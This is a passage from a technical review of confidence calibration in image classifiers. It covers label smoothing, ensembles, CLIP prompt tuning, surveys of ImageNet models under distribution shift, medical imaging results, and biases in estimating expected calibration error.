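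| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.8 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Before temperature scaling, the plain network was the worst calibrated on all four datasets. Afterwards, it did at least as well as label smoothing and focal loss on all four, though it only tied with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, and its lead over focal loss on SVHN was smaller than the variation between runs. A third method, which penalises large logits directly, beat the plain network on the newsgroup posts (2.7 points against 3.1) but did worse on all three image datasets. Focal loss also reduced accuracy, from 65% to 60% on CIFAR-100 and from 73% to 59% on the newsgroup posts.

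Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each method that gave the lowest ECE on the test data before temperature scaling. This makes the results for label smoothing and focal loss before scaling look better than they should. It may also make their results after scaling look worse than necessary, because a weaker setting would have left the network closer to one trained in the standard way.

The reversal probably happens because these methods discard information that recalibration needs. Müller and colleagues plotted the activations in the last layer before the logits. In a network trained without label smoothing, the images of each class formed a broad cluster, and an image's position reflected how much it resembled other classes. Label smoothing removed most of this information by pulling the training images of each class into a tight cluster, at equal distances from the other classes.

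Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that the methods make average confidence match accuracy but lose information about which images are hard. Even after temperature scaling, their smoothed CIFAR-10 network was overconfident in its less confident predictions. A single temperature can't fix that without making the other predictions underconfident.

Other comparisons of label smoothing reached similar conclusions. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) found that, on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling made networks trained without label smoothing at least as well calibrated as those trained with it. Minderer and colleagues compared ImageNet models trained with different amounts of label smoothing and recommended training without it and recalibrating afterwards.

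Some evidence also favours changing the training. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) cites experiments in which data augmentation or a modified loss beat temperature scaling alone, and looks for conditions under which temperature scaling provably fails while a change to training still works. It studies classes that overlap, so that the same kind of image can carry either label. Some ImageNet classes overlap in this way. For example, a photograph of a desk could equally be labelled "keyboard" or "mouse". The results of Wang and colleagues therefore don't rule out a benefit from changing the training on other data, and their experiments didn't include mixup.

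### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, usually of the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights. It classifies an image by averaging the networks' probabilities. This often improves accuracy and lowers confidence. If one network gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, and another gives "cat" 30% and "dog" 70%, the ensemble gives "cat" 55%, although the two networks' confidences average 75%.

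*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that an ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, because no member gives the ensemble's predicted class more probability than it gives its own top class. This helps when the members are overconfident, but it can leave the ensemble miscalibrated when the members are already calibrated.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and two networks use independent clues that are each right 80% of the time. Both networks always assign 80% confidence to their predictions, so both are calibrated. An ensemble averages their probabilities. On the 68% of images where the networks agree, the ensemble's confidence is also 80%, but it is right 94% of the time because both clues are rarely wrong at once. On the other 32%, its confidence is 50%, which matches its accuracy. The ensemble is therefore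 underconfident overall, with an ECE of nearly 10 points.

Rahaman and Thiery derived a formula for this effect with two classes. If $p$ is the predicted probability of one class and $Y$ is 1 when that class is correct and 0 otherwise, their score is

$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right].$$

It is zero for a calibrated network, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For the average of two networks,

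$$D\!\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right) = \frac{D(p_1)+D(p_2)}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(p_1-p_2)^2\right].$$

In the example, the two networks' probabilities differ by 0.6 on 32% of the images, so the last term is 0.058 and the ensemble's score is −0.058. Any disagreement between calibrated members also lowers the ensemble's score.

Wu and Gales prove that if the ensemble and each of its members have an average confidence equal to their own accuracy, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average. An ensemble of calibrated networks that exceeds their average accuracy must therefore be underconfident.

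This also happens outside image classification. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports that ensembles forecasting El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific, had a higher ECE than almost all of their well-calibrated members. Temperature scaling corrected the bias.

Rahaman and Thiery recommend calibrating the ensemble itself by averaging its members' probabilities and then fitting one temperature to the result, which keeps the predicted class the same. With small training sets, such as 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) instead applies a shared temperature to every member before averaging. This can change the predicted class, but it lets researchers check the calibrated members individually.

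Wu and Gales compared temperature scaling before and after averaging an ensemble's predictions on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of Wide ResNets had an ECE of 3.2 points without scaling, 1.9 with a separate temperature for each member and 1.8 with one temperature after averaging. The difference between the two methods was larger for LeNet, a small, older network, where the three figures were 11.6, 3.2 and 2.2 points.

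#### Combining ensembles with mixup

Mixup and ensembles both lower confidence, so using them together can lower it too much. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wen and colleagues found that adding mixup made ensembles more accurate but worse calibrated. They fixed this by applying mixup only to classes on which the network was overconfident, rechecking which classes those were after each pass through the training data. Heavy label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles on CIFAR-10.

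They say the problem also occurs on ImageNet, but their evidence for this is weak. They tested an ensemble whose four members share most of their weights. Mixup raised its ECE only from 2.0 to 2.1 points, and the selective version of mixup lowered it to 1.5. For full deep ensembles on ImageNet, they quote an ECE of 3.0 points from an earlier paper.

Experiments on single changes can't predict the calibration of a network trained with a whole modern recipe, which changes the network's design, training data, augmentation and loss together. In the CIFAR results, mixup can correct an overconfident network but harm the calibration of an ensemble, so its effect in a recipe depends on what else the recipe contains.

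### Tuning the prompts of CLIP

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text, can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. One part of the model turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text prompt such as "a photo of a tabby cat". CLIP compares the image with the prompt for each class, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. Its ECE on ImageNet is only about 2 points without tuning.

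Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with numbers learned from a few labelled images, while the rest of the model stays fixed. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for CLIP on some of the classes in each of 11 datasets, using 16 images per class, then tested it on those classes and on new ones. Tuning tended to make CLIP underconfident on the tuned classes and overconfident on the new ones. The researchers attribute this to changes in the gap between the top class's score and the other classes' scores, and to distortion of the relationships between class names that CLIP learned in its original training.

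Their repair adds two terms to the training loss. For each image, they calculate the margin $m$, the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. The first term,

$$-\alpha\,\text{mean}(m) + \beta\,\text{Var}(m),$$

favours margins that are large on average but similar across images. This can increase overconfidence on new classes, because it may also widen the lead of a wrong answer. The second term therefore keeps the mean and covariance of the tuned class descriptions close to those of the original CLIP. The ImageNet results, in percentage points of ECE, were:

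| Method | Tuned classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| CoOp (tunes the text prompt) | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| CoOp with temperature scaling | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| CoOp with the repair | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| MaPLe (tunes text and image prompts) | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| MaPLe with the repair | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The repair removed most of CoOp's calibration error on new classes, where temperature scaling had left 7.3 points. It also raised accuracy on those classes from 59% to 67%, but slightly worsened calibration on the tuned classes. On new classes, the repaired model was about as well calibrated as CLIP had been before tuning. The repair had little to correct in MaPLe, which had barely harmed calibration on ImageNet.

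Sharifdeen and colleagues also tested MaPLe on variants of ImageNet. The repair lowered ECE from 3.1 to 2.1 points on ImageNet-R and from 2.5 to 2.2 on ImageNet-A. It made almost no difference on ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the ImageNet classes.

#### Tuning on each test image

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adjusts CLIP's prompt for each test image without using labels. It makes many altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it, and keeps those that CLIP classifies most confidently. It then changes the prompt to reduce the entropy of CLIP's average prediction on these copies, which raises confidence whether or not the prediction is right.

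Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, found that reducing entropy during test-time prompt tuning raised confidence in wrong predictions almost as much as in correct ones. On photographs of textures, the average confidence of wrong answers was 61%.

One experiment used a different objective, which moves CLIP's prediction for the original image towards the average of its predictions for altered copies. If those predictions differ, their average is spread across several classes and confidence stays low. Before averaging, the method also sharpens the predictions for copies that CLIP classifies confidently and softens the others. On the texture photographs, the average confidence of wrong answers fell to 36%.

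They compared their method with C-TPT and O-TPT, two earlier repairs that keep TPT's objective and add a term that spreads the class descriptions apart. The ECEs in percentage points were:

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 2.1 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| TPT | 10.6 | 11.1 | 16.4 | 4.4 | 16.1 |
| C-TPT | 3.2 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
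| O-TPT | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| Method of Choi and colleagues | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

TPT raised accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 69.0% but increased the ECE fivefold. The new method kept about two thirds of the accuracy gain and removed most of the added calibration error, though CLIP without tuning was still better calibrated on ImageNet itself. The new method had the lowest average ECE over the four variants. Its lead over O-TPT came entirely from the sketches and ImageNet-A, and without the sketches O-TPT would have had a slightly lower average.

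## Surveys of trained ImageNet models, on original and shifted test images

The experiments described so far change one thing about a network and measure the effect on its calibration. Surveys instead take networks that other people have already trained and compare their calibration on the same test images. This shows how well calibrated the models people download are, and a survey can cover hundreds of them because the researchers don't have to train them.

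Two surveys reached nearly opposite conclusions. Minderer and colleagues (2021) found that the newest and most accurate image classifiers were also among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that more recent models were more accurate but worse calibrated. These models were underconfident, whereas the networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident.

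### The 2021 survey

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families on 79 sets of images: the ImageNet validation images, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C. Models in a family share a design and a training method but differ in size. Most of the families they discuss were trained first on a much larger collection of images (pretraining) and then on ImageNet (fine-tuning).

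Several of these families, including BiT, ResNeXt-WSL and SimCLR, are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. BiT is a set of ResNets pretrained on large labelled collections. ResNeXt-WSL was trained on social media pictures with their hashtags as labels, and SimCLR on pictures without labels. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer cut the image into patches instead of relying on convolutions, and MLP-Mixer combines the patches with simpler layers than a vision transformer does.

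Vision transformers, MLP-Mixer and BiT were all more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and the networks from 2017. The three families overlapped in calibration on their raw outputs but separated after temperature scaling. At any given accuracy, vision transformers then had a lower ECE than BiT, and BiT tended to have a lower ECE than SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL.

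Within most families, the larger models made fewer mistakes but had a slightly higher ECE. One of the larger vision transformers had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7 points, compared with 19.4% and 1.0 for a smaller one. This trend matches the one Guo and colleagues described but is much weaker. BiT models of every size were less well calibrated than equally accurate vision transformers.

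Pretraining on more images made the models more accurate but did not consistently change their calibration. For two sizes of BiT, the ECEs in percentage points after temperature scaling were:

| Pretraining images | Smaller BiT | Larger BiT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 1.85 | 2.72 |
| 12.8 million | 1.82 | 3.11 |
| 300 million | 1.85 | 2.36 |

Minderer and colleagues describe this as a 300-fold increase in data, though it is closer to 230-fold. The models in the table also differ in pretraining length, so the researchers trained new BiT models, varying only the number of images or only the number of training steps. The number of images again made no significant difference. Longer pretraining lowered the larger model's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 1.9 to 2.8 points.

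The paper suggested that a model's architecture largely determines its calibration, because neither size nor pretraining explained the differences between families, and the two best calibrated families were not convolutional. This argument by elimination leaves out other differences between the families, such as the loss function and how the training images were altered.

#### Shifted images in the 2021 survey

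On ImageNet-C, both the error rate and the ECE generally rose with the severity of the corruption. The ECE rose more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. It also rose more slowly for larger models than for smaller ones, so in most families the larger models became better calibrated than the smaller ones under severe corruption. The models that best combined accuracy and calibration on the original images also did so on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

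Accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated across the shifted test sets. For some model families, the ECE was close to a simple power of the error rate. Minderer and colleagues inferred that improving accuracy would continue to improve calibration. They also acknowledged that some correlation is expected, because adding random noise to a model's outputs would worsen both accuracy and calibration.

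#### Is it better to be accurate or well calibrated?

A user who has to choose between a more accurate model and a better calibrated one needs to know what mistakes cost. Minderer and colleagues considered a system that can decline to answer when its confidence is low, for example by sending a scan to a doctor. Suppose it declines on a share $r$ of the images at a cost of $a$ each, and a wrong answer costs $c$. If $e$ is its error rate on the images it does answer, the average cost per image is

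$$r\,a + (1-r)\,e\,c.$$

They compared two BiT models, one 8 points more accurate and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had a lower cost as long as the system declined to classify no more than about 70% of images. They also compared a ResNeXt-WSL model with a vision transformer that was 3 points less accurate but had an ECE 3 points lower. Again, the more accurate model had a lower cost in most settings. They concluded that users with costs like these should choose the most accurate model.

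However, this analysis provides little evidence about the harm miscalibration does, because it compares the models at the same $r$. Their costs can then differ only through $e$, which depends only on which images each model ranks as least certain. Halving every confidence value would ruin a model's calibration without changing that ranking or the cost. Miscalibration matters if a hospital instead refers every scan below a fixed confidence.

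### The underconfident models of 2025

Hekler and colleagues compared three newer models with three older ones:

| Model | Group | Design | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Older | Convolutional | None |
| ViT-B/16 | Older | Transformer | ImageNet-21k |
| Swin-S3-B | Older | Transformer | None |
| ConvNeXt-B | Newer | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k |
| BEiT-B/16 | Newer | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, first by filling in hidden parts of images, then with labels |
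| EVA-S/14 | Newer | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, by filling in hidden parts of images |

ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k are two names for the full ImageNet collection, which has about 14 million images. The researchers fitted the recalibration methods on a random tenth of the validation images and tested on the rest. They also used 97 shifted test sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

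On the original images, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4 points, while the older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8 points. ConvNeXt's ECE was higher because, as the reliability diagrams show, the newer models were less confident than they were accurate. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

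This kind of error is easy to correct on familiar images. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt to 1.6 points and that of the vision transformer to 2.1, leaving ConvNeXt, the more accurate of the two, slightly better calibrated. Isotonic regression and splines did better than temperature scaling on every model. Swin was the only one of the six that temperature scaling hardly helped, which suggests that it was overconfident in some predictions and underconfident in others.

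The two groups also behaved differently on shifted images. On ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1. On the corrupted images, the older models' ECE rose with severity, as expected, but the newer models' ECE fell even though they made more mistakes. On ImageNet-A, calibration became much worse for the older models and barely changed for the newer ones. ResNet-50 was at a particular disadvantage on this dataset, which consists of photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong.

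### How a shift can offset underconfidence

When images become harder, a model's confidence usually falls, but its accuracy falls further. Suppose a model's average confidence is $u$ points below its accuracy on the original images, and a shift lowers its accuracy by $s$ points more than its confidence. The model is then underconfident by $u - s$ points, so its calibration error shrinks as the shift becomes stronger, until $s$ exceeds $u$ and the model becomes overconfident. If a model starts out overconfident by $o$ points, the same shift increases its error to $o + s$.

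Fitting a temperature on the original images removes this buffer by raising the model's average confidence there by about $u$ points. If it raises confidence on the shifted images by the same amount, the model becomes overconfident on them by $s$ points, where before it was off by $|u - s|$. Recalibration therefore worsens calibration on the shifted images whenever $s$ is more than half of $u$.

A model with 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence is underconfident by $u = 9$ points. On shifted images, its accuracy drops to 76% and its confidence to 72%, so $s = 5$ and the model is still underconfident by 4 points. Recalibration would raise its confidence on these images to about 81%, which is 5 points too high. With a somewhat stronger shift, recalibration would compare much worse. For a model that starts out overconfident by $o$ points, recalibration helps because it reduces the gap from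 $o + s$ to $s$.

The results of Hekler and colleagues mostly follow this pattern. Recalibration improved the calibration of ResNet-50 and the older vision transformer under shift, though less on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-V2. It helped the newer models under mild corruption but not under severe corruption. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and by 3.4 points at severity 5, and the other recalibration methods also made EVA's calibration worse at these levels. Recalibrating ConvNeXt clearly helped on ImageNet-V2 but made its calibration worse on ImageNet-A.

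ConvNeXt was still underconfident on ImageNet-A before the correction, so the correction must have raised its confidence by much more than the gap between its confidence and accuracy. A temperature below 1 can do this when the model has low confidence on many images. Suppose the temperature is 0.8 and the probability outside the top class is spread evenly over the other 999 classes. A confidence of 77% then rises 19 points to 96%, while a confidence of 40% rises 37 points to 77%. A temperature that suits mostly easy images can therefore raise confidence far too much on hard ones.

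Recalibration carries a similar risk for satellite-image models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured the effect of temperature scaling on several of these models under image corruption. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of DOFA-Base by 1.7 points at severity 1 but raised it by 4.3 points at severity 3 and by 5.8 at severity 5. It lowered the ECE of OLMo-Base at all three levels. Knowing that the test images differ from the calibration images is therefore not enough to tell whether recalibration will help.

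### Why the two surveys disagree

Much of the conflict comes from comparing raw outputs with recalibrated ones. Minderer and colleagues relied heavily on ECE after temperature scaling to compare model families, since average overconfidence or underconfidence can hide other differences. Hekler and colleagues' main finding is about models without recalibration. After temperature scaling, their ConvNeXt was both more accurate and better calibrated than their vision transformer, as expected from the 2021 survey. That expectation failed for the raw outputs, which people use if they download a model and don't recalibrate it.

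The 2021 survey also contained an early example of the later pattern. Most of its models were slightly overconfident on the original images, but the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was strongly underconfident, and its ECE fell as the corruption became more severe. Minderer and colleagues argued that such a model is biased towards a high level of shift rather than better calibrated, and that it is worse calibrated when the shift is weak or absent. After temperature scaling on the original images, the family's ECE rose with severity, as it did for every other family.

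They suspected label smoothing, because EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family trained with it. Their advice to train without it came from a comparison that also included corrupted images. Before temperature scaling, some label smoothing always helped, but the best amount depended on the corruption's severity. After temperature scaling, the model trained without it had the lowest ECE at every severity. This supports their view that a model can have a lower ECE under shift because it is less confident in general, by an amount that happens to match the difficulty of the images.

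Hekler and colleagues have some evidence that the newer models are also more robust. Shifts raised confidence relative to accuracy less in the newer models than in the older ones. After recalibration, the newer models still had lower ECEs than the older ones, even under severe shift. Underconfidence can't explain this advantage, because recalibration had already corrected it on the original images.

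The other reason for the disagreement is the choice of models. With only three newer models, one per family, it is hard to tell a trend from the peculiarities of those three. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 326 ImageNet models. ConvNeXtV2-B, a successor to ConvNeXt, was right 87% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.0023, about half the average in most of the model groups they compared. Two recent transformers from the Hiera family scored 0.0130, so a recent, accurate model can evidently be well or badly calibrated. These values are not comparable with ECEs because the paper's measure is the geometric mean of the ECE and a related quantity.

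### Architecture, data and training recipe

It is hard to tell from a survey which feature of a model is responsible for its calibration, because models that differ in one respect usually differ in others. In the comparison of six models, all three newer ones were pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, while two of the three older ones had no pretraining. The newer models also used different training recipes (the loss function, alterations to training images, length of training and similar choices). Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data and recipe as possible causes of the underconfidence and say that separating them would require large-scale training experiments, which they did not attempt.

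Larger surveys give some clues because they contain pairs of models that differ less. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) examined 523 ImageNet classifiers in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. Across all the models, ECE had almost no correlation with accuracy or the number of parameters. Within single families, the correlation was often strong, but it could be positive or negative. Larger and more accurate models had a higher ECE in DLA, a convolutional family, but a lower one in XCiT, a family of transformers. Two surveys that each covered only one of these families could therefore report opposite trends.

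The same survey suggests that architecture alone does not determine calibration. One group of vision transformers was better calibrated than all other models, and the best of them, a very small model, had an ECE of 0.54 points. But vision transformers trained with different recipes did not have this advantage, even with a similar amount of training data. Galil and colleagues examined the recipes but could not identify what made the successful ones work. Hesse and colleagues also found little difference between architectures when they compared 46 convolutional networks with 46 transformers of similar size. On their measure, the average calibration error was 0.0048 for the convolutional networks and 0.0046 for the transformers.

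Changing the training recipe but not the architecture had larger effects. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed in only one aspect of training and found that distillation improved ECE the most. Distillation trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, and it often helped even when the teacher was much worse calibrated. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 architectures trained in the usual way with the same architectures trained with more recent recipes. The average calibration error was 0.0044 with the usual training, 0.0048 with a recent recipe of 100 passes through the data, 0.0026 with one of 300 and 0.0030 with one of 600. In the 2021 survey, longer training had made BiT worse calibrated, so the effect of training length seems to depend on the rest of the recipe.

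The role of pretraining data is still disputed. Hesse and colleagues found that models trained on the full ImageNet collection had little more than half the calibration error of models with the same architecture trained only on the competition's 1,000 classes, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Minderer and colleagues found no such benefit in their experiments with BiT. These experiments are better evidence about the number of images because they trained the networks themselves and kept the number of steps constant, while people who release models pretrained on the larger collection may also change other parts of the recipe. The survey of 326 models is also unclear about whether better calibrated models are generally more accurate, since it reports in one passage that they are and in another that there is no significant correlation.

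An experiment can hold more of the training procedure constant than a survey of already trained models can. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying animals, chest X-rays, mammograms and tissue slides. Some started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are pretrained on broad data so they can be adapted to many tasks. It used the same strengths of label smoothing and entropy regularisation throughout. The models that started from foundation models were consistently better calibrated on both familiar and shifted images.

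This matters for the dispute because Hekler and colleagues' survey also appears as *Foundation Models Redefine Calibration in Deep Neural Networks*, whose abstract describes ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT as foundation models and associates them with higher calibration errors on familiar images. MAE, one of the foundation models in the experiment, learned by filling in hidden parts of images, as BEiT and EVA did. The experiment therefore makes it less likely that this kind of pretraining causes poor calibration by itself, and more likely that the way models are finally trained on ImageNet matters. It does not settle the question, because some of its tasks have far less training data than ImageNet. Networks trained from random weights on so little data may overfit, which would make any pretrained model look good by comparison.

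### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also adapted four kinds of model to medical images. They started from ResNet, ConvNeXt, BEiT and a vision transformer with weights already trained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer, trained that layer alone for a while and then trained the whole network. The four datasets were:

| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
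| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |
| Magnified photographs of skin | 10,015 | Seven types of lesion |
| Scans of the retina | 109,309 | Four conditions |

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. ConvNeXt had been worse calibrated than the vision transformer on ImageNet, so the ImageNet ranking did not carry over to these datasets. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that convolutional networks suit medical images because they pick up local textures and edges, which transformers may lose by cutting images into patches.

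The ranking of recalibration methods changed too. Isotonic regression and splines had done better than temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable on the medical images. This may be partly because some of the datasets were small, and flexible methods need larger calibration sets. Still, the two temperature scaling methods helped much less on the breast, chest and retina images than on the skin images.

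The improvement under shift also disappeared. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images in 15 ways, the ECE of every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, rose along with its error rate. BEiT's ECE rose the least, but ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE overall. Since the architectures were the same as on ImageNet, the researchers conclude that the unusual behaviour there came from the models' training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data. But the final training also used a different recipe from that of the ImageNet models, which could explain the result equally well.

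Older designs can be underconfident too, as medical studies from 2026 show. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on brain scans for tumours. Both were underconfident, although ResNet-50 belonged to the older, overconfident group in the ImageNet survey. Their average fitted temperature was 0.62, and temperature scaling reduced their ECEs from about 7 points to about 2. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) also reports temperatures below 1, for three networks that classify cells from cervical smears. Most of its configurations were more than 99% accurate. A model that is right 99% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 1 point on average, so any large error in its average confidence must be underconfidence.

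Correcting a model's underconfidence at one hospital can make it more confident in its wrong answers at another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for a ResNet and a DenseNet on chest X-rays from CheXpert, then applied them unchanged to X-rays from a different hospital. All the temperatures were between 0.74 and 0.82. The effect on ECE was mixed, but confidence in wrong answers rose consistently. On a yes-or-no question, a temperature below 1 always raises the confidence of any answer not at exactly 50%, right or wrong. At a temperature of 0.746, for example, 75% becomes 81%. The increase is therefore not separate evidence of failure, but if answers above a fixed confidence threshold skip review by a doctor, more wrong answers will skip it.

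### CLIP without tuning

Minderer and colleagues found that two versions of CLIP, neither tuned on ImageNet, were well calibrated for their accuracy. Galil and colleagues agreed that untuned CLIP models tend to be well calibrated. The best CLIP model in their survey had an ECE of 1.3 points, lower than 96% of the models they tested, but it had an added final layer trained on ImageNet. For some other CLIP models, adding such a layer made calibration worse.

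These results do not extend to every model trained in the same way. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 51 untuned CLIP models and 32 fine-tuned ones with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. The untuned models had learned from 80 million to 2 billion examples, drawn either from WIT, OpenAI's own collection of images and text, or from a collection called LAION. They were not consistently better calibrated than the other classifiers, and their calibration depended on the source and amount of training data. The earlier conclusion was based on a much smaller range of CLIP models.

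Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models did better in this comparison after temperature scaling. With a temperature fitted on ImageNet, the models remained reasonably well calibrated compared with the other groups on shifted test sets, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and sketches of ImageNet classes. CLIP's training data may contain many drawings and renditions, so such images are not necessarily as new to CLIP as to a model trained only on ImageNet photographs.

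Further training on ImageNet does not reliably improve CLIP's calibration. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that few fine-tuned CLIP models were better calibrated than the untuned versions, even before any recalibration. However, Hesse and colleagues found that untuned vision-language models were much worse calibrated than ordinary classifiers with the same kind of image network. The 24 vision-language models they tested, including CLIP, had an average calibration error of 0.0337, against 0.0044 for the ordinary classifiers. Because this measure combines ECE with another quantity, the difference can't be converted into percentage points of ECE or compared with the 1.3 points that Galil and colleagues measured.

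## Statistical studies of the calibration error itself

Most of the comparisons so far rest on the expected calibration error (ECE). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of many ImageNet classifiers to between 2 and 4 points, and more flexible curves reduced it to 0.4 for one network. Statisticians have studied how accurately the ECE can be estimated from a limited number of images, and what a low value does not establish even when the estimate is accurate.

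### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

Grouping predictions into bins can hide errors that cancel. Suppose the bin for confidences between 80% and 90% holds 500 predictions made at 82%, of which 87% are right, and 500 made at 88%, of which 83% are right. The average confidence and the accuracy in the bin are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the confidence of every prediction in it is off by 5 points. With unlimited data, a binned estimate never exceeds the true error.

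*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) recalibrated VGG16, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet and measured its calibration error with different numbers of bins. The estimated error was about 2 points with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. These figures are for a root-mean-square version of the error, but ordinary ECE followed the same pattern.

Chance pushes the estimate up instead. A bin of 100 predictions at 80% confidence will rarely contain exactly 80 correct answers, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these chance differences add up. Minderer and colleagues give a formula for the resulting bias in the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, for a bin of $n_i$ images:

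$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(C) - 2\,\text{Cov}(C, A)\bigr)$$

Here $A$ is 1 when a prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $C$ is the prediction's confidence. The bias shrinks as the number of images in the bin grows. It is also smaller for accurate classifiers, because $A$ varies little when nearly all predictions are right, and for classifiers that are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

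For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the expression in brackets is the average of $C(1-C)$. Minderer and colleagues sorted 40,000 test images into 100 bins of 400. In a bin at 80% confidence, chance alone typically produces a gap between confidence and accuracy of $\sqrt{0.16/400}$, or 2 points. At 99% confidence, the gap is 0.5 points. With a realistic mix of confidences, such as a ResNet-152's on ImageNet, a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an ECE of about 0.8 points. The smaller vision transformer in their survey had an ECE of 1.0, so most of its measured error could be noise. Noise also complicates the VGG16 result, because using more bins leaves fewer images in each and makes the estimate noisier. A rise in the estimate is evidence of hidden error only if it is larger than the added noise would produce, and only the excess counts.

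The number of bins can determine whether accurate models look better or worse calibrated than inaccurate ones. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for BiT models after temperature scaling and found a nearly straight line, which sloped up or down depending on how many bins they used. With many bins, noise adds more to the ECE of the less accurate models, which makes the accurate ones look better calibrated by comparison. This bias can't explain their finding that larger models within a family had a slightly higher ECE, since the bias at 100 bins works against it. They also repeated their main comparisons with other binning schemes, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. The models that best combined accuracy and calibration were mostly the same each time.

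### How many images a measurement needs

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, estimated how large the bias is in practice by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they could calculate. They fitted smooth curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, drew artificial test sets from these curves, and compared the measured error with the true one.

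The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers. With 5,000 images, such a classifier could appear to have an error of 2 points. To detect a true error of 2 points reliably, the researchers needed more than 10,000 images, and with fewer than 500 they could detect only errors above 10 points. They used the root-mean-square version of the error, and the detection test spread confidences evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes outcomes noisier than on ImageNet. Even so, the results cast doubt on small differences measured on the smaller shifted test sets. ImageNet-A has only 7,500 images, so a drop in ECE from 2.5 to 2.2 points there, like the one Sharifdeen and colleagues reported, is weak evidence of an improvement.

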